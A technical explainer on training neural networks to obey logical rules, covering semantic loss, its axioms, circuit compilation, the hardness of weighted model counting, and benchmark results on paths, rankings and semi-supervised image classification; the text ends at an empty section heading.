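# Training neural networks to obey logical constraints: semantic loss, rule distillation and their limits

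## How a logical rule can become part of training

Training with logical constraints is a group of machine-learning methods for problems where people have labelled examples and also know rules that every correct output must obey. Such a rule, or constraint, is a logical statement that divides the possible outputs into allowed and forbidden ones. For example, a photo classifier should pick exactly one class, and the edges that a route planner selects should form a path. Ordinary training uses only the examples, and the network often fails to learn the rules from them. Researchers have known this for more than a decade, according to *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026). Constraint-based methods therefore translate the rules into arithmetic that training can use. The wider field that combines logical statements with neural networks is called neurosymbolic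 AI.

### What training does

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph coded as numbers, and returns raw scores, which a last step converts into probabilities, usually with the sigmoid or softmax function. Sigmoid turns each score a into e^a / (1 + e^a) separately, so "dog" and "outdoors" can both come out likely. Softmax exponentiates all the scores and divides each by their sum, so the probabilities add up to 1 and raising one class's score lowers the probabilities of the others. Softmax in effect already applies a logical rule, since Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024) show in *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* that imposing "exactly one class is true" on independent yes/no outputs produces it. To get a definite answer from sigmoid outputs, one usually counts anything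 above 0.5 as true.

Training needs a loss function, which produces a single number that is large when the output is bad. The standard one for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Gradient descent computes, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. These slopes make up the gradient. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) describes standard training as a search for the weights with the lowest average loss over the data. Gradient descent only works if the loss responds to small changes in the weights.

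Cross-entropy also needs a label, the correct answer for that input, which takes people time to produce. Unlabelled inputs are usually easy to get. A rule lets training make some use of them, because "both a shark and a trout" is wrong whichever fish is in the photograph. For this reason *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (2024) singles out rule penalties as well suited to training sets in which only some examples have labels.

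### Writing the rule down

The simplest notation is propositional logic: variables that are true or false, joined by "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). For three classes, "exactly one" reads

(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₃) ∧ (¬X₂ ∨ ¬X₃).

The first bracket requires at least one variable to be true, and the other three together rule out any two being true at once. Three of the eight possible assignments satisfy the formula.

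First-order logic adds variables that range over objects. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, a survey by Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), uses the example ∀x (Shark(x) → Fish(x)), which means that every image that shows a shark shows a fish. Replacing x with a particular image gives a grounding of the rule, such as Shark(photo 17) → Fish(photo 17), which is an ordinary propositional formula. The number of groundings can become unmanageably large. With 10,000 images, a rule about single images has 10,000 groundings, and a rule about triples of images has a trillion.

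Rules about sequences of varying length need a different representation, because a propositional formula has a fixed list of variables. A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. A finite automaton describes such a set with a machine that has finitely many states. It reads the sequence one symbol at a time, changes state according to a fixed table, and accepts or rejects at the end. The running example in *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (Mezini, Umili and colleagues, 2025) has three activities, a, b and c, and the rule that every a must eventually be followed by a b, as if a opened a case and b closed it. The regular expression for this rule is `([bc]|a[ac]*b)*`, a chain of blocks that are each either a single b or c, or a stretch that starts with a and ends with b. The automaton needs two states, "nothing pending" and "pending". Reading a leads to "pending",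 reading b leads back to "nothing pending", and reading c changes nothing. The automaton accepts if it ends in "nothing pending".

Regular expressions and finite automata can describe the same sets of sequences. People who specify rules about sequences often prefer temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) explain in *DeepDFA* that any formula in the version of temporal logic for finite sequences can be translated into a finite automaton. The automaton is doubly exponential in the size of the formula in the worst case, but is often small in practice.

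### Why a formula gives no gradient

Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.8 for "shark" and 0.3 for "fish". Rounded, that is a shark and not a fish, so the formula Shark → Fish is false. A slight change to a weight might raise "fish" to 0.31, but the formula stays false until "fish" crosses 0.5, when its truth value jumps. The slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jump, so gradient descent can't use it to adjust the weights. The same problem arises in recent work on richer logics, such as *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (2026), which uses three truth values instead of two.

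One solution is to calculate the probability of breaking the rule. Suppose the network gives "shark" a probability of 0.8 and "fish" 0.3. If each label is drawn independently with its predicted probability, the probability of "shark but not fish" is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. This is the network's violation of the rule, the total probability it gives to forbidden outputs. Raising "fish" to 0.31 lowers the violation slightly, to 0.552, so training has a gradient to follow. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced semantic loss, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that remains for allowed outputs.

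Another way is to replace the logical connectives with arithmetic on truth values between 0 and 1. *Augmenting Neural Networks with First-order Logic* (2019) treats such functions as smooth surrogates for the ideal function, the true/false indicator, which has no usable derivative. *Neurosymbolic Framework for Concept-Driven Logical Reasoning in Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition* (2026) describes a system for recognising human actions that builds "and" and "or" out of products. These products agree with ordinary logic whenever the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but between those values a surrogate can behave in ways that the original formula doesn't.

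Another approach, used in *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators* (2023), keeps the rounding. The loss checks the formula against rounded outputs, and during backpropagation a straight-through estimator passes the gradient across the rounding step as if that step were not there.

### Where the rule can enter

The most common place is the loss. Xu and colleagues simply add a term:

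total loss = existing loss + w × rule penalty.

The number w determines how much the prediction loss can rise for a given reduction in the penalty. After training, the network runs the same way and at the same speed as before, and nothing stops it from breaking the rule. Giunchiglia and colleagues state bluntly that methods of this kind cannot guarantee that the network will obey the rule.

A rule can also act through a teacher, as in rule distillation, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2016. Each round of training uses the rules to correct the network's predictions, and the corrected predictions serve as the teacher. The network, the student, learns to imitate them while still learning from the true labels. It may imitate them imperfectly, so this method does not guarantee that the network obeys the rules either.

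Building the rule into the output layer enforces it more strictly. The system sets the probability of every forbidden output to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1, both in training and afterwards. Softmax is the simplest case. However, every prediction then requires some logical computation, which can be heavy for a complicated formula.

Finally, in constrained inference, one trains the network as usual and applies the rule only at prediction, by choosing the most probable output that the rule allows. Ledaguenel and colleagues prove that, with the same trained weights and independent yes/no outputs, this never does worse than plain rounding. Rounding picks the most probable output overall. If that output is correct, it obeys the rule (they assume that all true labels do), so constrained inference picks it too. One can also change the rule later without retraining, because training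 never involved it. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) uses a similar repair step, in which a solver takes the network's rounded answer and flips as few entries as possible to make it valid.

### Local and non-local constraints

How hard a rule is to use depends a good deal on how much one has to check to find a violation. A constraint is local if its violation shows in one output, one step or one adjacent pair of steps. "Exactly one class" is local. In *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024) use another local rule for generated levels of the video game Super Mario Bros., which requires a left body tile below the top-left tile of a pipe. A two-by-two window of tiles is enough to check this rule, so they could slide one small formula across the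 level instead of writing a huge formula for all of it.

A constraint is non-local if its violation shows only across distant parts of an output, across several examples, or across all possible inputs.

The rule "every a needs a later b" links distant steps of one sequence. The sequence "a c" breaks it, "a c b" obeys it, and "a c b a" breaks it again. Mezini and colleagues conclude that one can judge such a rule only on the complete sequence, because later symbols can reverse any earlier success or failure. This is awkward for a model that generates one symbol at a time. A temporal rule such as "c must never occur" is easier, because the first c puts the automaton in a failing state from which no continuation leads to acceptance. Training can then penalise the exact step that went wrong.

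Rules that link several examples come up in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. If P entails H, and H contradicts Z, then P must contradict Z. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) give three sentences on which a model of the time broke this rule: "John is on a train to Berlin", "John is traveling to Berlin" and "John is having lunch in Berlin". Each judgement concerns a different pair of sentences, so the error shows only when all three judgements are compared. Tool support for such rules is still incomplete. The benchmark generator that Buleshnyi and colleagues released in November 2026 does not support constraints across examples, which they call a significant gap.

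Other rules cover every possible input. A neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a standard research test case. One requirement is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is dangerously close. Flinkow and colleagues write such requirements as ∀x (P(x) → Q(f(x))), where P describes a region of inputs and Q restricts the output of the network f there. The region may contain no training examples. It also contains infinitely many possible sensor readings, so testing a sample can find a violation but cannot rule one out. DL2, a 2019 system for turning formulas into losses, already separated the last two kinds of rule. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) reports that DL2's "training set constraints" relate sampled inputs to each other, while its "global constraints" cover all inputs within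 a small distance of a given one.

### Accuracy and satisfaction are separate measures

Accuracy measures whether outputs match the correct answers, while satisfaction measures whether they obey the rule. The two can differ widely when outputs have many entries. Xu and colleagues trained a small network, without any rule, to mark the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with some edges removed. It got 85.91% of the individual edge labels right, but only 5.62% of its outputs were entirely correct and only 6.99% were valid paths. This gap is less surprising given that a 4-by-4 grid has 24 edges. If each label were right 86% of the time independently of the others, all 24 would be right in fewer than 3% of cases.

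A better network narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Ahmed and colleagues report on a standard image network trained on 10,000 terrain maps from the game Warcraft II, each 12 by 12 cells. The network marks the shortest route from corner to corner, weighted by terrain. It labelled 97.7% of cells correctly, but only 56.9% of its routes were valid. An error rate of 2.3% averages about three wrong cells per map, and one missing cell can cut a route in two.

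A model can also satisfy a rule and still give the wrong answer. A planner that always chose the longest detour between the two requested points would always satisfy the path rule but almost never find the shortest path. In experiments with real-valued outputs, Buleshnyi and colleagues tightened the constraints on the task and trained a network without using them. Its prediction error fell, but its outputs landed further from the nearest allowed value.

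A rule of the form "if … then" holds trivially whenever the "if" part is false, so Li and colleagues measure violations in two ways. Global violation is the share of all cases that break the rule, while conditional violation is the share among cases where the "if" part holds. They tested BERT, a widely used language model of the time, on the rule that contradiction is symmetric: if P contradicts H, then H contradicts P. A model that never predicted a contradiction would have a global violation of zero on this rule. After training on all of SNLI, a standard set of labelled sentence pairs, BERT broke the rule on 18.6% of all test pairs, and on 60.3% of the pairs where it predicted a contradiction in at least one direction. A BERT-based model that scored about 90% on SNLI's own test set broke the three-sentence rule in about 46% of the triples where it applied.

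## Semantic loss: penalising probability on forbidden outputs

In the shark example, the network leaves a probability of 0.44 for allowed outputs, so its semantic loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. Xu and colleagues define the loss for any propositional rule α and any list of predicted probabilities p = (p₁, …, pₙ):

L(α, p) ∝ −log [ sum, over all assignments x that satisfy α, of q₁(x) × q₂(x) × … × qₙ(x) ],

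where qᵢ(x) is pᵢ if x makes the variable Xᵢ true, and 1 − pᵢ if x makes it false.

In the formula, an assignment x is one complete output, such as "class 1 yes, classes 2 and 3 no". If we draw each output variable independently, with its predicted probability of being true, the product is the probability of drawing exactly x. Adding up the products of all allowed assignments gives the probability that a draw obeys the rule. This sum is called weighted model counting because logicians call an assignment that satisfies a logical formula a "model" of it. The negative logarithm turns a probability of 1 into a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The sign ∝ leaves a constant factor open, which the weight w in the total loss absorbs.

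Take the rule "exactly one of three classes" and the prediction p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.2). Three assignments satisfy the rule:

- only class 1: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336
- only class 2: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096
- only class 3: 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056

The probabilities of the outputs with exactly one class add up to 0.488, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.488, or about 0.72. The remaining 0.512 is the probability of violating the constraint, made up of 0.224 for no class and 0.288 for two or three classes.

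A more confident prediction, (0.95, 0.02, 0.02), assigns a probability of 0.914 to allowed outputs and has a loss of about 0.09. The prediction (0.02, 0.95, 0.02) has the same loss, even though it is badly wrong if the photograph shows class 1, because the rule requires a single class but doesn't specify which. Since the formula doesn't use labels, semantic loss can be computed on unlabelled inputs, but it can't replace labels altogether.

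At (0.6, 0.3, 0.2), a small rise in p₁ increases the allowed probability at a rate of 0.18, while a rise in p₂ or p₃ decreases it at rates of 0.24 and 0.26. Gradient descent on this term alone therefore raises the probability of the most likely class and lowers the other two, whether or not that class is correct. For this rule, the loss is near zero only when one probability is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. A prediction of one third for each class has a loss of about 0.81, although its probabilities add up to 1, because independent draws from it produce exactly one class only 44% of the time.

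*Mutual Exclusivity Loss for Semi-Supervised Deep Learning* (Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen, 2016) had already used the same sum for the exactly-one rule, but its loss is minus the sum, without the logarithm. Taking the logarithm divides the slope by the allowed probability. This roughly doubles the slope when that probability is 0.488 and multiplies it by 100 when it is 0.01, so semantic loss pushes much harder on predictions that violate the rule badly.

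### The axioms behind the formula

Many other functions also fall as the probability of allowed outputs rises. Xu and colleagues justify their choice by listing axioms that a loss for logical rules should satisfy and proving that only one function satisfies them all.

The first is monotonicity. If every assignment that satisfies α also satisfies β, then the loss for α is at least as large as the loss for β for any prediction. For example, every path in a graph is also a tree, so the loss for requiring a path is never smaller than the loss for requiring a tree.

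It follows that equivalent formulas get equal losses. If α and β have the same satisfying assignments, monotonicity applies in both directions, so each loss is at least as large as the other. The definition also shows this directly, because the sum depends only on which assignments satisfy the formula, not on how the formula is written. For example, one can write "exactly one of three" as four bracketed clauses joined by "and", which is the usual encoding, or as the three allowed cases joined by "or". Both give 0.488 for the prediction above. Fuzzy logic losses lack this property, so the way a rule is written can change what the network learns.

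Under the identity axiom, the loss is zero when a formula fixes the value of every variable and the network predicts exactly those values with probabilities of 0 and 1. Together with monotonicity, this means that any certain prediction that obeys a rule has zero loss for that rule. For example, a network that outputs one valid ranking with certainty has zero loss under the rule "any valid ranking", even if a different ranking is correct.

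The third axiom ties the loss to ordinary training by requiring it to be proportional to −log p when the rule is a single variable X, and to −log(1 − p) when the rule is ¬X, where p is the predicted probability of X. These are the cross-entropy losses for the labels "true" and "false", so a label is a special case of a rule. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) applies the same correspondence to language models. If we write a text as a long "and" of next-word predictions, the semantic loss of that formula is the usual training loss for the text.

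This third requirement rules out the most obvious alternative, which is to use the violation, one minus the allowed probability, as the loss. The violation satisfies monotonicity and identity. But if the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.01, the violation is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1, while cross-entropy is 4.6 and would keep growing as the probability fell.

The axioms so far don't determine the loss for an arbitrary formula. Two more, which Xu and colleagues place in their appendix, settle most of what remains. Additive independence requires that when two rules concern separate sets of variables, the loss for both together is the sum of the two losses. Applied to single variables, it makes the loss for "X₁ and X₂" equal to −log p₁ − log p₂, which is −log(p₁p₂). This is the negative logarithm of the probability that two independent draws both come out true, so the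 axiom introduces independent sampling as an assumption. The assumption causes trouble in training for some rules, though it may look harmless because p contains only one number per output and no information on how the outputs vary together.

The other is exponential additivity. For some constant K and any two rules that can't both hold, K^(−loss) for "one or the other" must equal the sum of its values for the two rules. Any rule is an "or" of its allowed assignments, and no two assignments can hold at once, so this produces the sum in the definition. For a single variable, K^(−loss) has the form p^c for "true" and (1 − p)^c for "false", and additivity also fixes c. "X or not X" always holds, and a further axiom gives such a formula zero loss, so the two terms must add up to 1 for every p, which is possible only if c = 1. The loss is therefore −log of the allowed probability, times a constant.

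The uniqueness theorem states that semantic loss is the only function, up to this constant, that satisfies all the axioms. This is less surprising than it sounds, because additive independence is the multiplication rule for independent events and exponential additivity is the addition rule for exclusive ones, both rewritten in terms of losses. Accepting them more or less means agreeing to use a probability. The theorem does not show whether training with this loss produces better networks, which has to be tested by experiment.

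### Compiling a rule into a circuit

The sum for three classes has three terms, but a rule about a ranking or a route can allow an enormous number of outputs. Listing them for every training example would take far too long. Xu and colleagues therefore compile the rule, once and before training, into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates whose inputs are the variables and their negations. One suitable circuit for the three-class rule is

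(X₁ ∧ (¬X₂ ∧ ¬X₃)) ∨ (¬X₁ ∧ ((X₂ ∧ ¬X₃) ∨ (¬X₂ ∧ X₃))).

In words, either class 1 is true and the others are false, or class 1 is false and exactly one of the others is true. To get a probability out of the circuit, one puts pᵢ in place of Xᵢ and 1 − pᵢ in place of ¬Xᵢ, turns every "and" into a multiplication and every "or" into an addition, and works upwards. For p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.2):

- ¬X₂ ∧ ¬X₃ becomes 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56
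- (X₂ ∧ ¬X₃) ∨ (¬X₂ ∧ X₃) becomes 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38
- the whole circuit becomes 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.38 = 0.488

A second pass, from the top down, computes the slopes, starting with a slope of 1 at the top. An addition passes its slope unchanged to each input, and a multiplication passes each input its slope times the value of the other input. X₁ receives 0.56 and ¬X₁ receives 0.38. Since 1 − p₁ falls when p₁ rises, the net slope for p₁ is 0.56 − 0.38 = 0.18, the same as by direct calculation. Dividing by −0.488 gives the slope of the loss, about −0.37, and ordinary backpropagation continues from there to the network's weights. Both passes take time proportional to the size of the circuit.

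The savings come from sharing intermediate results. For n classes, the direct formula has n terms with n factors each, so the work grows with the square of n. With a well-built circuit, it grows only in proportion to n. The circuit can process the classes one at a time, keeping just two running values: the probability that no class so far is true and the probability that exactly one is. In the example, these are 0.4 and 0.6 after the first class, then 0.28 and 0.54 after the second. After the third, the probability that exactly one class is true is 0.488.

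Replacing gates with arithmetic gives the right answer only if the circuit has two properties.

The first is determinism, which means that the inputs of an "or" gate can never be true together. If X₁ and X₂ have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, adding them gives 0.9 for X₁ ∨ X₂, but the correct probability is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72, because the sum counts twice the case in which both are true. The equivalent formula X₁ ∨ (¬X₁ ∧ X₂) is deterministic, so adding the probabilities of its two parts gives the correct result, 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72.

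The second is decomposability, which means that the inputs of an "and" gate share no variables. Multiplying probabilities is correct for independent events, and two subformulas that share a variable are generally not independent. For example, in the usual four-bracket encoding of the three-class rule, multiplying the correct probabilities of the brackets (0.776, 0.82, 0.88 and 0.94) gives 0.526 instead of 0.488.

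With both properties, computing the probability takes linear time, as *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (2018) explains. Decomposability is easy to verify by comparing lists of variables. Determinism depends on what the subformulas mean, and checking it for a given gate is computationally hard. In practice the compiler guarantees determinism by how it builds the circuit, for instance by splitting on whether a variable is true or false, as the circuit above does with X₁. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2011) compares many target forms and finds that only the deterministic ones support fast counting. Even so, hard rules can remain impractical because the circuit itself can grow exponentially with the rule.

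### Learning from unlabelled images

Xu and colleagues first tested the exactly-one rule on three ten-class image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They kept a small, balanced set of labels and hid the rest. The network learned from the labelled images in the usual way and from the unlabelled ones through semantic loss. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST they used a fully connected network, trained it for 20 passes over the data and repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds. They chose the weight of the semantic loss on separate validation images, and 0.005 was nearly always best.

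The table gives test accuracy in percent. The last column shows ladder networks, a leading method at the time, which are also trained to remove noise from their internal signals.

| Data and number of labels | Labels only | With semantic loss | Ladder network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | 78.46 | 98.38 | 98.94 |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 94.26 | 98.78 | 99.16 |
| MNIST, all | 99.34 | 99.36 | 99.43 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 100 | 69.45 | 86.74 | 81.46 |
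| Fashion-MNIST, 500 | 78.12 | 89.49 | 85.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1,000 | 80.94 | 89.67 | 86.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, all | 89.87 | 89.81 | 90.46 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 77.13 | 81.79 | 79.60 |
| CIFAR-10, all | 90.96 | 90.92 | not given |

Most of semantic loss's 20-point gain on MNIST comes from rewarding confident predictions on unlabelled images, rather than from the information in the rule that every image shows exactly one digit. If images of one class form a cluster, the easiest way to be confident about all of them is to run the boundary between classes through the sparse regions between clusters, and that boundary is often the right one. A penalty on entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a prediction is, has the same effect without any logic. With 100 labels, it brought the same network to 96.27%, so about 18 of the 20 points come from rewarding confidence in general and 2 from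 the particular way semantic loss does it.

Sajjadi and colleagues had found much the same with their version when they trained convolutional networks with labels on 1% of the data. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, the error rate was 26.77% with labels only, 21.12% with an entropy penalty and 19.02% with the exactly-one sum. On street-view house numbers, the two penalties did about equally well, with error rates of 15.23% for entropy and 15.30% for the sum, compared with 21.53% with labels only. They suggest that the labels on NORB were too few for the entropy penalty to make the classes mutually exclusive.

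Confidence alone isn't enough to improve accuracy either. Xu and colleagues also tried self-training, which periodically uses the network's own predictions as labels when their confidence exceeds 95%. With 100 MNIST labels, this reached 72.55% accuracy, which is worse than training on the labelled images alone.

The CIFAR-10 result deserves less weight than the others. It comes from a single trial with a ten-layer convolutional network, so its variation between runs is unknown. Because the network also differed slightly from the one in the ladder experiments, Xu and colleagues compare each method's gain over its own baseline, which was 4.66 points for semantic loss and 2.93 for ladder networks. They add that a rival method had already beaten their accuracy by 5 points.

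When training used all the labels, semantic loss changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point on all three datasets. A large network can fit the training labels almost perfectly, and every label obeys the rule. The semantic loss on the training data is then almost zero, so it has little effect on training.

These accuracies date from 2018, and image recognition with few labels has since improved by other means. *SemiOccam* (Yann, Zhang and Xing, 2025) fits a simple statistical model to features from a large pretrained vision network, with no term for a logical rule. With only four labels per class and minutes of training on one graphics card, it passed 95% accuracy on two of three common datasets.

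More informative rules can still make up for missing labels, at least with the models of a few years ago. Ahmed and colleagues trained a network to find entities in text and the relations between them, using a rule that lists which types of entity each relation can connect. They measured F1, which combines the share of predicted relations that are correct with the share of true relations the network finds. On ACE05, a mixed-genre collection of texts, semantic loss raised F1 from 4.9 to 12.0 with three labelled examples per relation, and from 33.0 to 38.5 with 75. On a collection of scientific texts, it nearly doubled F1 with 75 examples per relation, from 12.5 to 23.7.

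### Paths and rankings

In their other experiments, Xu and colleagues used harder rules and gave the network every label. They chose small, simple networks to show the effect of the loss rather than set records.

The first task is the shortest-path problem on the 4-by-4 grid. The input is the two points and a list of the missing edges, about a third of the total. The rule requires the marked edges to form a simple path between the two points, meaning one that never visits a point twice. As the appendix describes it, the formula contains nothing about missing edges. There were 1,600 examples, 60% of them for training.

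The second task uses the rankings that 5,000 people gave to ten types of sushi. The network takes a person's ranking of six types as input and predicts the order of the other four. It has 16 yes/no outputs, one for each pairing of item and position, and the rule requires one position per item and one item per position. Of the 65,536 possible combinations of outputs, 24 satisfy the rule.

| Task and training (results in %) | Valid outputs | Fully correct outputs | Correct single entries |
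|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, labels only | 6.99 | 5.62 | 85.91 |
| Paths, with semantic loss | 69.89 | 28.51 | 83.14 |
| Sushi, labels only | 2.72 | 1.01 | 75.78 |
| Sushi, with semantic loss | 55.28 | 13.59 | 72.43 |

Semantic loss made ten times as many paths valid and five times as many fully correct, so the share of valid paths that were correct fell from about 80% to about 41%. The share was higher without semantic loss presumably because the network then produced a complete path only in easy cases. Most of the newly valid paths connect the right points by the wrong route, which the rule allows.

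Single-entry accuracy drops mostly because a network can score well on that measure without ranking anything. In the sushi task, only 4 of the 16 correct entries are "yes", so a network that answers "no" everywhere gets 75% of entries right, almost exactly what the network without semantic loss achieved. Leaving an item out makes one entry wrong, and putting it in the wrong position makes two wrong. A network that always gives a complete ranking can therefore get fewer entries right even as it gets more rankings entirely right. For comparison, picking one of the 24 valid rankings at random would be right about 4% of the time.

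About 30% of the path predictions and 45% of the sushi predictions still broke the rule after training. Like any penalty, semantic loss does not guarantee that predictions obey the rule, and no logical step checks them at test time, as *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out. The loss is also computed from probabilities, while the prediction is made by rounding them. If each of three classes has a probability of one third, allowed outputs receive 44% of the probability, but all three values round to zero and the network predicts no class.

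To address this gap, Ahmed and colleagues added a penalty on entropy, computed only over the valid outputs, so that the network settles on one of them instead of spreading its probability over several. Valid paths rose from 69.9% to 91.6%, but fully correct ones only from 28.5% to 30.1%. For sushi, valid rankings rose from 69.8% to 96.0% and correct ones from 15.0% to 18.2%. Their sushi figures for semantic loss alone are higher than those of 2018, although the results without it are the same. On the Warcraft maps, semantic loss raised the share of valid routes from 56.9% to 67.4%, and the entropy term raised it to 69.8%. Fully correct routes rose from 44.8% to 50.9% and then 55.0%. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) describes a layer that builds the rule into the output, so every output on such tasks is valid.

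In later tests by other groups, semantic loss also improved validity much more than correctness. Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026), in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*, generated artificial data in which a network had to classify two objects and the relations between them, subject to rules about which combinations can occur. On one of their four datasets, semantic loss raised the share of valid predictions from 29% to 98–99%, while the share of exactly correct predictions stayed at 13–14%. They also report fewer exact matches when the loss is weighted more heavily, though the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

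*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison, covering 18 tasks with five random seeds each. With the correct formula, semantic loss never lowered the share of valid predictions, but its effect varied widely. The share of valid sushi rankings rose from 6% to 88%, while single-entry accuracy fell from 76% to 72%, much as in 2018. The share of valid sudoku solutions rose only from 11% to 23%, and on a task about patterns of coloured shapes, the share of valid predictions rose from 19% to 21%. F1 hardly changed on most tasks, with the main exception of sudoku, where it rose from 0.74 to 0.85.

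In the same experiments, Bortolotti and colleagues also had language models write the formulas from descriptions in plain English, and some of these formulas were wrong. One was too strict. It allowed only 2% of the outputs that the correct rule allows, so it excluded most of the labels in the training data. Training with it lowered the share of valid predictions by 23 percentage points and F1 by 0.05. A formula for the Warcraft maps was too lenient, allowing 1.75 times as many outputs as the correct one, but training with it still raised the share of valid predictions by 1 to 8 points, depending on which language model had written it.

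## Two limits of semantic loss: the cost of counting and independent outputs

Computing semantic loss requires the total probability of all allowed outputs for every training example. A compiled circuit makes this quick to compute for "exactly one class", but for other simple-looking rules the circuit itself becomes enormous. For example, a network that ranks n items, as in the sushi task, has n² yes/no outputs, and n! of the possible combinations are valid.

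| Items | Network outputs | Valid rankings | Sets of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 3,628,800 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | about 1 million |
| 40 | 1,600 | 8.2 × 10⁴⁷ | about 1 trillion |

The number of valid rankings is easy to compute, but each ranking has its own probability, and computing the loss requires the sum of these probabilities. Instead of adding them one by one, a circuit places the items in turn and keeps one running total for each set of positions already taken. One total per set is enough because the arrangement of earlier items within those positions doesn't affect where later items can go. This takes 2ⁿ totals (the last column) instead of n! terms, which is easy for 10 items, feasible for 20 and impractical for 40.

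Weighted model counting is #P-complete. The class #P contains the problems of counting solutions when each solution is quick to check, and a #P-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. No known algorithm solves such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is trivial. For example, it is easy to write down a valid ranking, but the weighted sum over all rankings is, up to a simple factor, the permanent of a matrix, and Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent is #P-complete.

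A rule compiles to a small circuit if one can read its variables in some order and remember little about the earlier ones. For "exactly one class", one need only remember whether a class has been true so far. For a path across a grid, one must remember how the pieces drawn so far connect at the edge of the region already read, and the number of possibilities grows quickly with the grid's width. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) reports circuits of 2,408 nodes for a 4-by-4 Sudoku, 6,610 for paths on the 4-by-4 grid, and 1,110,234 for routes on the 12-by-12 Warcraft maps. A full 9-by-9 Sudoku has 6.67 × 10²¹ valid grids, and researchers treat it as out of reach for exact compilation. As recently as October 2026, Bortolotti and colleagues dropped problems from their benchmark because the circuits became too large.

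Once a circuit exists, it can now be run quickly. The usual software evaluates a circuit one node at a time, which makes poor use of a graphics card's ability to do thousands of operations at once. KLay sorts the nodes into layers by their height above the inputs, merges duplicates, and computes each layer in one step. On a graphics card, KLay took 1.59 milliseconds for a forward and backward pass through the Warcraft circuit with a batch of 128 examples. The node-by-node method took 11.5 seconds on an ordinary processor and 18.9 seconds on the graphics card. The neural network took 2.8 milliseconds, so evaluating the rule now takes less time than running the network. KLay doesn't speed up compilation, which remains #P-hard.

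### Estimating the gradient

*On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) shows that the slopes are hard to estimate reliably in general, even though gradient descent can tolerate some error in them. The slope of the allowed probability for one output is the allowed probability if that output is certainly true, minus the allowed probability if it is certainly false. A method for computing counts therefore also gives the slopes, and a short argument with one extra variable shows the reverse, so computing the exact gradient is #P-complete too. Estimating the gradient within a guaranteed relative error is NP-hard, even if the method may occasionally fail, so a fast way to do it would also solve a huge range of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

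The obvious way to estimate the allowed probability is to draw random outputs from the network's probabilities and check which obey the rule. The number of draws needed is inversely proportional to the allowed probability. If an untrained network gives every output a probability of 0.5, about one draw in 2,700 is a valid ranking of four items. For ten items, it is one in 3.5 × 10²³.

Sampling gets easier as the network becomes confident. Maene and his co-authors trained a network to read handwritten digits when the only labels were the sums of two four-digit numbers. The sampled gradient was useless at first, but after about 700 training steps it pointed in nearly the same direction as the true gradient. However, they had used exact gradients for those steps. They also prove that in the worst case nearly all outputs must already be on the right side of 0.5 before sampling works, so a network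 that depends on sampling may never reach the point where sampling works.

Their own estimator, WeightME, draws only from the allowed outputs. Under mild conditions, the number of draws it needs doesn't grow with the formula. Each draw is a hard problem, for which they use a solver that searches for assignments satisfying a formula. Such solvers often work well in practice, but they aren't guaranteed to be fast.

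### Approximations and what they give up

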